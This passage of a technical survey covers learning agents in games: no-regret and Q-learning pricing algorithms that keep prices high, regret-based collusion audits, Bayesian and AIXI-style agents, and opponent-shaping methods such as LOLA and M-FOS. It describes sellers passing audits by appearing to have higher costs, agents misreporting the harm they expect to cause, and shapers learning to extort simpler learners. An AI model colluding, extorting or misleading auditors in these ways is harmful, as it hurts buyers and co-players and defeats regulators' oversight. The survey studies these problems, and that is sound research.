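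Low regret alone does not explain this result. Nisan and Zerah also studied a market where buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, production is free and the competitive price is 2. They proved that no-regret sellers can sustain prices as high as they like by alternating between two price levels. For example, if both charge 10 in 99 per cent of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, each earns about 9.9 a round, half of it from the rounds at 1,000. Against the same prices from its rival, a seller that used one fixed price throughout would have earned at most about 7.1 a round with a price a little below 10, and about 9.8 with one a little below 1,000, so neither seller has any regret.

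The definition of no regret permits this pattern, but that doesn't show that common algorithms produce it. Requiring no swap regret rules it out, because a seller could have earned 7 instead of 5 in the rounds where it charged 10 by charging about 8.

To explain why ordinary algorithms compete, Nisan and Zerah define a broader class, domination-avoiding learners, which rarely choose an action if another has done better in almost every past round. The class includes Hedge, all no-swap-regret learners and many other standard methods. When two sellers use these learners, the highest price soon has a worse record than a lower one, so both sellers abandon it. The next-highest price then no longer undercuts anyone, so they abandon that too. A similar process removes prices that are too low.

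At the end of this process, prices are within two grid steps of the competitive price, or about 0.08 on the 15-price grid. The collusion index is therefore at most roughly 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the audited Q-learners. The proof covers two symmetric sellers with the same type of demand as in the earlier experiments, so the result may not hold in less regular markets.

The result also holds for sellers that remember past prices, because a seller that ran a separate copy of Hedge for each pair of previous prices would still be domination-avoiding. Nisan and Zerah argue that the result does not apply to Q-learners because they count future profits and can therefore pass up an immediate gain to avoid a price war. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Hartline cites experiments in which Q-learners with no memory of past prices also reached high prices because of errors in their estimates.

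Avoiding dominated actions protects buyers in pricing games, but it also leads learners to stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection does better than cooperation in every round. Whether that is good depends on whether cooperation would have hurt anyone outside the game.

### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when only one seller is a no-regret learner. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every sale, buyers pay up to 1 and production is free. With finely spaced prices, competition would push the price close to 0. One seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, and the other then looks for a profitable response.

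In one example, the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round and never reacts to its rival. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, although neither seller has threatened the other.

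The second seller can do better with a different mix of prices, in which its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p for every p from 0.37 up to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in this range, and a slight adjustment to the mix makes a price near 1 its best choice. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also averages about 0.37 a round. Buyers therefore pay about 0.74, compared with a monopoly price of 1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this level numerically for grids of up to 200 prices. They also proved that prices stay well above the competitive level as the grid becomes finer, but the level their proof guarantees is much lower than 0.74.

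If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching algorithms. Calvano and colleagues treated punishment as part of what makes high prices collusive, to distinguish collusion from a failure to maximise profit. In this market, both sellers maximise profit, neither punishes the other, and prices are still high.

Yet the second seller has high regret. The learner always charges nearly 1, so a fixed price just below that would have earned the second seller nearly 1 a round instead of 0.37. In practice, the learner would have lowered its own price in response. The regret calculation leaves out this response, as it did against tit-for-tat.

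Prices fall when both sellers use common methods such as Hedge. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. However, their upper bound on the time this takes grows with k^(3k) for k prices, which is about 10^78 for 20 prices. The bound probably greatly overstates the time needed, since Nisan and Zerah's simulations of a somewhat different market converged within a million rounds.

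### Auditing sellers by their regret

Regulators could require every seller to have low swap regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) develop an audit for this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, building on a 2024 proposal. They call swap regret "calibrated regret". In the market with one learner and one random seller, the learner would meet this requirement and the random seller would not. If both sellers complied, their prices would approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, which counts as competitive under the proposal.

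For each round, the auditor needs the price charged, the amount sold and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among prices, but not the seller's source code. To estimate how much the seller would have sold per round if it had always charged a given price, the auditor divides sales in each round at that price by the probability of choosing it, counts every other round as zero, and averages over all rounds. If a seller charges a price 10 per cent of the time and sells 0.4 units whenever it does, each of those rounds counts as 4 units and the average over all rounds is 0.4.

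The original version of the audit required sellers to try every price occasionally. Hartline and colleagues relax this requirement because a firm may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For prices a seller never tried, they assume the sales that would make the seller's regret highest, so the seller passes only if its regret is low even under that assumption.

Precise audits may need a lot of data. The earlier audit comes with a guarantee that it will pass sellers with regret up to a target r and fail those above 2r. The number of rounds needed grows with

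(k · highest price / (α · r))² · log(k/δ),

where α is the lowest probability of any price and δ is the chance of a wrong verdict. Halving the target quadruples the data needed. With 15 prices up to 2, α and r both 0.01, and δ of 5 per cent, the expression is about 5 × 10¹¹. The theorem leaves out a constant factor and covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds. But a seller that changes prices once an hour would produce fewer than 9,000 rounds a year.

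An audit for ordinary regret would be easier to pass, but a rival can manipulate sellers that meet only that standard. Hartline gives an example in which a rival plays one way for half the game and then switches. The learner's totals from the first half still count heavily against the action that is now best, so the learner spends most of the second half on an action that suits the rival. The rival averages about 1 per round, though it could get at most 0 by announcing a strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. A no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each action it uses and adjusts sooner. Hartline and colleagues built a pricing example in which such manipulation raises both sellers' revenue while both keep low ordinary regret.

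A seller can also pass the stricter audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. The auditor may know only a range for the seller's cost, in which case it passes the seller if any cost in that range makes the seller's regret low. In the Q-learning sellers' market, two sellers that both charge 1.775 look perfectly competitive to an auditor who assumes each unit costs about 1.35, although the true cost is 1. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of Q-learning sellers and recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable.

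Some lawmakers have instead tried to stop algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a blanket ban would also prohibit competitive learners. In their main example, a learner has three actions, which pay 1/2, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. No fixed action earns more than 0 overall. A learner without swap regret must use the first action throughout the first half, in case those payoffs continue. In the second half, it can use that action for at most a quarter of all rounds. Beyond that, it would have done better to play the third action every time it played the first. It therefore plays the second action for at least a quarter of the game and averages at least 0.25 a round.

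If a learner beats every fixed action in this way, its choices carry useful information about what its opponent is doing. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games this is unavoidable when a no-swap-regret learner faces one that adjusts gradually, as Hedge does. Their result counts against banning all implicit information exchange, and they still favour audits based on sales data. But the result relies on specially built games, and such information would be worth little in the duopoly where domination-avoiding learners settle close to one competitive price.

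### Low regret alongside serious harm

An observer can estimate an agent's regret from that agent's record alone, without rerunning the game. But regret measures the gains an agent missed, not the harm it did to others. The table compares regret and harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players repeat the same moves every round, with harm measured relative to cooperating.

| What the agent does | Agent's regret | Other's loss |
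|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 0 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 0 | 3 |
| Defects on a defector | 0 | 4 |

A regret audit would pass two players that always defect, because each has zero regret, even though together they earn 4 less than they could. It would fail two players that always cooperate. A regulator wants this result when the players are sellers and cooperation means high prices, but it is the wrong result when the game affects only the players.

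Even in a market, regret is a poor measure of the size of the harm. When both Q-learning sellers charge 1.775, each has a regret of about 0.03 a period, while buyers lose 0.27 compared with competition. At the monopoly price, each seller's regret is about 0.07 and buyers lose 0.39. Regret more than doubles while the harm rises by less than half, so an auditor could not calculate the harm by multiplying regret by a fixed number.

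In congestion games, an observer can use regret to limit the possible loss to the group. If the agents' regrets add up to R per round, the smoothness argument for linear delays gives

average total cost ≤ 2.5 · best total cost + 1.5R.

For the three drivers on the detour, R is 0 and the total is 15 minutes, so the best possible total is at least 6 minutes. An observer who knows that delays are linear can therefore tell, without calculating the best routes, that better routing would save at most 9 minutes.

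The bound does not attribute those 9 minutes to individual drivers. If one driver alone returned to its own roads, its journey would still take 5 minutes, but the total would rise from 15 to 16 because it would delay another driver. By the one-agent-at-a-time measure, each driver's detour saves the others a minute, even though the three detours together add 9 minutes to the total.

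## Bayesian agents that model the world and each other

A Bayesian agent keeps a set of models of its environment, including the other agents in it, and uses them to forecast where each plan would lead. This lets it account for how a partner will react, which a no-regret learner doesn't do because it evaluates its actions by how they would have done in the past. Theorists have proved that, under one demanding condition, groups of Bayesian agents approach a Nash equilibrium, which may be mutual cooperation or permanent defection.

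### Weighing models and planning ahead

Each model gives a probability for what the agent will observe next. The agent first gives each model an initial weight, called its prior. After each observation, it updates the weights using Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The agent's own forecast, called a Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average of the models' forecasts. To choose an action, it works through possible sequences of actions and observations and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

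Suppose an agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It has two hypotheses about its co-player, which are that it always defects or that it plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects and defecting from then on. Under both hypotheses, the co-player makes the opposite move by mistake one time in ten. The agent gives each hypothesis 50 per cent weight and cooperates for three rounds.

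| Round | Co-player's move | Weight on grim trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 90% |
| 2 | Defects | 50% |
| 3 | Defects | 10% |

The weights on grim trigger and constant defection both start at 0.5. In round 1, the weight on grim trigger falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the weight on constant defection falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1.

When the weights are equal, defecting earns an average of 3 in the current round and cooperating earns 1.5, but a grim-trigger partner would never cooperate again after a defection. Over the whole game, defecting from now on is worth 15.6, while cooperating until the weight on grim trigger falls to 10 per cent is worth 19.4. At that weight, defecting is worth 14.3 and cooperating for one more round is worth 14.0, so the agent defects. It never returns to cooperation, because both hypotheses now predict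 the same behaviour.

The agent can wrongly give up on cooperation. Against a real grim-trigger partner, it does so in one game out of nine after encountering enough mistakes. The partner's average payoff then falls from 3.2 to 0.9 a round.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized Bayesian agent. Its models cover every environment that a computer program could simulate, and each model's prior weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A model that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general or average over all the models.

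AIXI is appealing because its prediction errors are bounded. If the true environment has prior weight w, the expected sum of the mixture's squared prediction errors over all future steps is at most ln(1/w). If w is 5 per cent, the bound is about 3. It covers only predictions about the consequences of actions the agent takes.

### When Bayesian agents reach an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who each know their own payoffs and play a best response to their beliefs about the others. With two players, a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. If this holds for both players, they eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least approximately.

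If the agent's mixture over possible opponent strategies gives the true strategy positive weight w, it assigns every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. The evidence therefore cannot rule out the true strategy, and the agent's forecasts converge on the true probabilities. Once the forecasts are almost correct, a best response to them is close to a best response to the opponent's real strategy.

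Players' forecasts become accurate only for moves that are actually made, so a player may keep a false belief about how its opponent would react to a move it never tries. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that such false beliefs matter little in repeated games where everyone sees every move, because the players still behave nearly as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium. This result fails in more general environments, where agents may see different things and don't know in advance what each action would earn them.

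The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two Bayesian agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9 and no mistakes, and each gives weight p to the other playing grim trigger and 1 − p to it always defecting. Cooperating in the first round and then playing the best reply is worth

30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p,

and defecting from the start is worth

14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p.

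Cooperating is better if p exceeds 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. Two agents that start with p at 7 per cent cooperate forever, each playing exactly like grim trigger, while two that start at 5 per cent defect forever. In both pairs, the agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, predict each other perfectly after one round and play a Nash equilibrium. Yet the first pair earns 6 a round and the second earns 2, because their starting values of p differ by two percentage points. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the agents avoided harming each other.

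### Why AIXI agents fail the condition

A grain of truth is harder to arrange in general than in a small example. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a set of strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs over this set is also in the set, so two Bayesian agents with such beliefs always have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, defect forever.

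Adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property. The best reply to tit-for-tat can be to alternate between defection and cooperation, which no strategy in the set does. Adding that strategy would change the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which might again fall outside the set. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) shows that learning can fail even in very simple games where players lack some information. The players almost never learn to predict each other, even roughly, or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

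AIXI has the same problem, even though its models cover all computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so those models don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI agent. When two AIXI agents interact, each gives zero weight to the true model of the other, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein fix this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query to find out whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The given program may itself query the oracle.

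Questions of this kind can lead to paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold p, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the answers are consistent.

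An agent can use the oracle to choose its best action. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of cooperating − value of defecting + 1)/2,

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent cooperates. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random and the agent then randomises, as it must in games such as matching pennies.

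The agent is now itself a program that consults the oracle, so the set of all such programs contains the Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over that set. The set of computable environments lacked this property. Leike and colleagues also proved that a computer can approximate one such oracle. The approximation's answers eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have.

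A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. An agent might begin with a strong belief that departing from its current policy would bring zero reward forever. It never departs, so it never finds out that the belief is false. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one agent keeps playing the same side of the coin in matching pennies even though the other wins two-thirds of the time.

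Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one model at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again, so it occasionally tests models it thinks unlikely. Leike and colleagues state that if every agent does this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response tends to 1 in any computable environment. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

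These results describe long-run behavior, and some harm may be permanent by then. An agent that defects to test whether its partner forgives will learn the answer, but if the partner plays grim trigger, that defection permanently ends cooperation.

### A version that runs on a computer

Dynamic Hedge AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, designed for a single agent. It starts with a few models and receives new ones as it goes, for example from a human expert. It works like this:

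1. Each model reduces the history to answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the co-player defect last round?", and predicts the next answers and reward from them.
2. For each available action, each model estimates the total reward over a fixed number of future steps.
3. The agent averages these estimates using the models' weights and takes the action with the highest average.
4. It observes the reward and multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that reward. This is a form of the Hedge rule, and with the settings used in the tests it is the same as Bayes' rule.
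5. When a new model arrives, the agent gives it the weight it would have if its past predictions had been exactly as good as the agent's own.

For example, suppose two models start with weight 1 each and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the next reward. Their weights become 0.9 and 0.3. The agent's forecast was the average, 0.6, so a model added now gets a weight of 0.6. After rescaling, the three have 50, 17 and 33 per cent of the total weight. The new model can influence decisions at once without displacing the model that has done best.

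In practice, each model is itself a mixture of simpler models. A data structure built on D yes-or-no questions can average over 2^(2^D) of them in time proportional to D, so ten questions are enough to average over 2^1024.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on rock-paper-scissors against a fixed, biased opponent; a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a small grid; and an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. Every 4,000 steps they replaced the model with the lowest weight, and the new models became more informative over time. On the taxi and epidemic problems, the agent did far better than two methods based on decision trees. It also adapted faster than a version in which new models started with the weights of the models they replaced. In rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than one of the tree methods, though it eventually played optimally.

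None of these tests included a second learning agent or a social dilemma. The agent's formal guarantee is also limited. It compares the agent's forecasts of its future reward with those of the best available sequence of models, and bounds the expected total squared difference by

4 · k · H³ · (largest reward)² · ln(number of models seen),

where H is the planning horizon and k is the number of times the best model changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with H = 10, one change and 20 models, this is about 300,000. A forecast over eleven rounds can be wrong by at most 55, or 3,025 when squared, so the bound rules nothing out for the first hundred rounds. The theorem also assumes that the environment behaves like the models in that best sequence. It gives no assurance about a co-player that none of the models resembles.

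Ng and colleagues adapted the agent for groups. Their agents also forecast the payments they will owe, and they submit their weighted values to a mechanism that chooses everyone's actions. The researchers describe the agent as a practical approximation of Leike and colleagues' reflective agents, and argue that the grain-of-truth condition has "a realistic chance" of holding because new models keep arriving and the language for describing them is very expressive.

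That is an argument rather than a proof. A language that could describe a co-player helps only if someone supplies the right description, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shifts much of the learning to the human expert. Exploration is another gap, because the convergence result for unknown games relies on Thompson sampling, whereas the original Dynamic Hedge AIXI always takes the action that looks best.

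### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents described so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they model. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded" agents, whose models cover the whole universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, and updates its weights after both. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

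Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. It gives weight s to the possibility that the other player runs the same program and so makes the same choice, and 1 − s to the possibility that the other player chooses at random. Before deciding, it thinks itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 + s)/2. If it defects, it expects the other to defect with the same probability. The expected payoffs are

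cooperating: 3(1 + s)/2 = 1.5 + 1.5s

defecting: (1 + s)/2 + 5(1 − s)/2 = 3 − 2s.

The embedded agent cooperates if s is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian agent with no evidence about its partner would expect the partner to cooperate half the time, whichever action the agent itself chose. It would therefore defect, because its expected payoff would be 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating.

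This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence and picks the one that would lead it to expect the best outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Since neither player's choice affects the other's, a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and partly because it fits how current AI models predict sequences. Their conclusion about cooperation therefore depends on a disputed view of rational choice.

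Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an embedded agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions about itself and others become accurate along the actual path of play. In repeated games, groups of these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions. The agents must also give every possible history some probability, or they could not work out what an unexpected action of their own would imply. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable sets of models exist, using reflective oracles and an alternative they developed.

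These theorems allow cooperation but do not guarantee it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that AIXI's bias toward short descriptions always creates some link between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about others, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. In the example above, though, a link of 20 per cent would leave both players defecting. An agent that has become almost certain it will defect also gets no evidence about what its twin would do if it cooperated.

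Cooperation between similar agents can also harm others. Suppose two sellers in the price duopoly reason this way and choose once between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Each charges the monopoly price if it assigns a probability of more than about 37 per cent to its rival running the same program. Buyers are then worse off, even though the sellers have exchanged no messages and made no threats.

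### Asking an agent what harm it expects

A Bayesian agent forecasts the results of each action before it acts, so an observer could use those forecasts to calculate how much harm the agent expects to cause by defecting, without rerunning the environment with a different action. The expected harm is the co-player's expected total reward if the agent cooperates minus the co-player's expected total reward if the agent defects.

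The table gives these figures for the agent that believes its co-player either plays grim trigger or always defects, with γ = 0.9 and no mistakes. It compares defecting from the start with cooperating in the first round and then playing the best reply.

| Weight on grim trigger | Expected harm, first round only | Expected harm, whole game |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.95 | 4.85 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 12.50 |
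| 100% | 3.00 | 21.00 |

The horizon matters most when the agent expects its partner to react. An agent that is certain its partner plays grim trigger reports a harm of 3 if it looks one round ahead and 21 if it considers the whole game. An agent with a short horizon can therefore report its estimate accurately and still leave out most of the harm.

The harm an agent reports also depends on its models. An agent that gives grim trigger a weight of 5 per cent defects and expects to do 4.85 of harm. If its partner does play grim trigger, the actual harm is 21. The agent's pessimism about its partner leads it both to defect and to underestimate the harm of defecting. It discovers the mistake after one round, when it sees its partner cooperate, but by then its defection has ended the cooperation.

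A model can also predict the agent's own reward well and be wrong about everyone else's. Dynamic Hedge AIXI scores its models only on the agent's own rewards and, in the group version, its payments. If an agent's pollution never affects its own reward, a model that ignores the people downstream loses no weight. Ng and colleagues' arrangement partly avoids this, because each agent reports what outcomes are worth to itself and the mechanism calculates the harm from all the reports. It still leaves out people or agents that submit no report.

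An agent that must pay for the harm it reports has a reason to report less than it expects. Suitable payments can reward honesty, but an observer would still want to check the reports. In a simulation, the observer can replay the game with the other action and compare the result with the agent's forecast. Outside a simulation, the observer sees only the outcome of the action the agent took. An agent could therefore build a record of accurate forecasts about real events while misreporting what would have happened if it had cooperated.

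## Opponent shaping: agents that steer how others learn

A Bayesian agent can forecast how a co-player will react to a move. An opponent shaper also predicts how its own behaviour will change what the co-player learns, and uses this to steer that learning. ("Opponent" here means any co-player.) Shapers have learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where independent learners tend to defect. They have also learned to extort simpler learners, teaching them to cooperate while giving little in return.

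### The LOLA update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method of this kind, LOLA. The paper compares it with a "naive learner", an independent learner that follows the gradient of its own return. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected discounted returns V₁ and V₂. If agent 1 is a naive learner, it changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and δ is the step size.

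A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the co-player's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here η is the step size that the agent assumes its co-player uses. If the co-player's update is small, this return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant, gives the LOLA update:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

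The first term is the naive learner's gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own parameters alter the direction of that change.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q. Their returns are

V₁ = 1 + 4q − p − pq and V₂ = 1 + 4p − q − pq.

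The agent gains 4 − p for each unit increase in q. The co-player's gradient is −(1 + p), which falls by 1 for each unit increase in p. The LOLA agent therefore changes p in proportion to

−(1 + q) − η(4 − p).

Both terms are negative, so LOLA pushes the agent towards defection more strongly than naive learning does. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so an agent that defects more reduces its co-player's incentive to defect. The size of this effect depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting gains 1 in both cases, so the shaping term would be zero in a one-round game.

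### How the update favours tit-for-tat

Repetition changes the sign of the shaping term for some parts of the policy. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after the co-player cooperates and with probability b after it defects. The co-player cooperates with a constant probability q, and γ is close to 1, so the first round hardly matters. The agent then cooperates in a share b + (a − b)q of rounds, and the co-player's gradient is

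(a − b)(4 − 2q) − (1 + b).

Raising a makes cooperation more attractive to the co-player, and raising b makes it less attractive. The table shows how a LOLA agent would adjust each probability if a, b and q all start at 0.5 and η is 0.1.

| | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after cooperation (a) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| Cooperate after defection (b) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

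The agent becomes more likely to return cooperation and much less likely to forgive defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once a reaches 0.8 and b falls to 0.3, for example, the co-player's own gradient points towards cooperation. The result depends on the assumed step size, η. If η is below about 0.07, the ordinary gradient outweighs the shaping term for a, and the agent becomes less likely to return cooperation.

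Foerster and colleagues tested this with agents that remember the last round, using a discount factor of 0.96 and 50 training runs. When the agents could calculate their gradients exactly, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent, against 20.8 per cent for naive pairs. LOLA agents earned an average of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 from mutual cooperation, while naive learners earned −1.98, close to the −2 from mutual defection. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, LOLA's probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4 per cent.

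Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with a naive learner in a separate set of runs.

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 | −3.98 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2.08 |

The naive learner earned less than its LOLA partner but 0.45 more than it would have earned with another naive learner. An agent that expected its co-player to use LOLA, and tried to shape how it learned, gained nothing by doing so. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which earned −1.14.

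### Treating a whole learning run as one game

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. An agent can estimate the parameters from the co-player's moves, but LOLA then works less well. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own rather than the other player's, but this fell to around 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies. LOLA can also settle on a poor equilibrium. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a Stag Hunt it tends towards the outcome worth 1 to each player rather than the one worth 4.

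Chris Lu and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with M-FOS, short for model-free opponent shaping. It treats the co-player's whole learning run as one long game:

1. The shaper plays an episode with a co-player that has just started learning.
2. The co-player updates its policy.
3. The shaper chooses the policy it will use in the next episode, based on what has happened so far.
4. After many episodes, the shaper adjusts its way of choosing policies to raise its total reward over the run.

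The shaper learns by trial and error that giving up reward in an early episode can increase its total reward if the co-player learns something useful to the shaper. It does not need to differentiate through the co-player's learning.

It can learn extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix how the two players divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. Over many rounds, its average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as its partner's does, whatever the partner does. A partner that always defects earns 1, while one that always cooperates earns 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73. A partner learning from its own reward therefore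 has reason to cooperate.

The pair's total of 5.64 is close to the maximum of 6, so an observer who looked only at the total would miss the extortion. The partner earns 1.09 less per round than it would under mutual cooperation, but 0.91 more than under mutual defection, where two naive learners usually end up.

M-FOS can be much more exploitative. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested it again in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where a player scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator and each player scores 3 when both cooperate. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds, M-FOS averaged 3.88 a round against a naive learner, which averaged 1.08. Against SHAPER, a related method that relies on a memory of past play, M-FOS scored only 1.42 and SHAPER 1.35. In Chicken, they scored 0.06 and 0.26 because both kept driving straight.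 Lee and colleagues suggest that these agents learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. A version of M-FOS that also trained against other M-FOS learners averaged 2.99 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it played against itself.

### A simpler shaping rule

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid simulating the co-player's updates altogether. They assume that the co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of the action to the co-player and β sets how closely its choices follow those values. Their agent uses an ordinary policy-gradient method but replaces its advantage, meaning how much better an action is than its average, with

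own advantage now + βγ · (discounted sum of own earlier advantages) · (co-player's advantage now).

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the co-player, and βγ is 0.2. If the agent's earlier advantages sum to +2, the formula gives −1 + 0.2 · 2 · 3 = +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If they sum to −2, it gives −2.2, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. In effect, the agent rewards a co-player when their past interaction has gone well and punishes it when things have gone badly.

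Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions on how the policies are parameterised. They also prove that the term is zero when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. This keeps cooperative equilibria stable, but it also prevents the term from moving two agents out of permanent mutual defection.

Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the open Harvest tests, five copies of the trained agent faced two agents that overharvest. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an exploitative agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.94. This result is from the best of ten training runs, so it does not show how reliably the method works.

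Lee and colleagues could not reproduce Duque and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma result in any of six runs. They had to reconstruct the experiment because its code had not been released, so the failure may come from their reconstruction. The method also requires an estimate of how much the co-player values each outcome, so Duque and colleagues made both agents' valuations public in a bargaining game.

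### Cooperation that grows out of extortion

Earlier shaping experiments often paired a learner that updates quickly with a shaper that updates slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one agent can be both. Their agents use neural networks that remember every round of a 100-round game. They can adapt to their partners during a game, which researchers call in-context learning, and training then changes the networks' weights between games.

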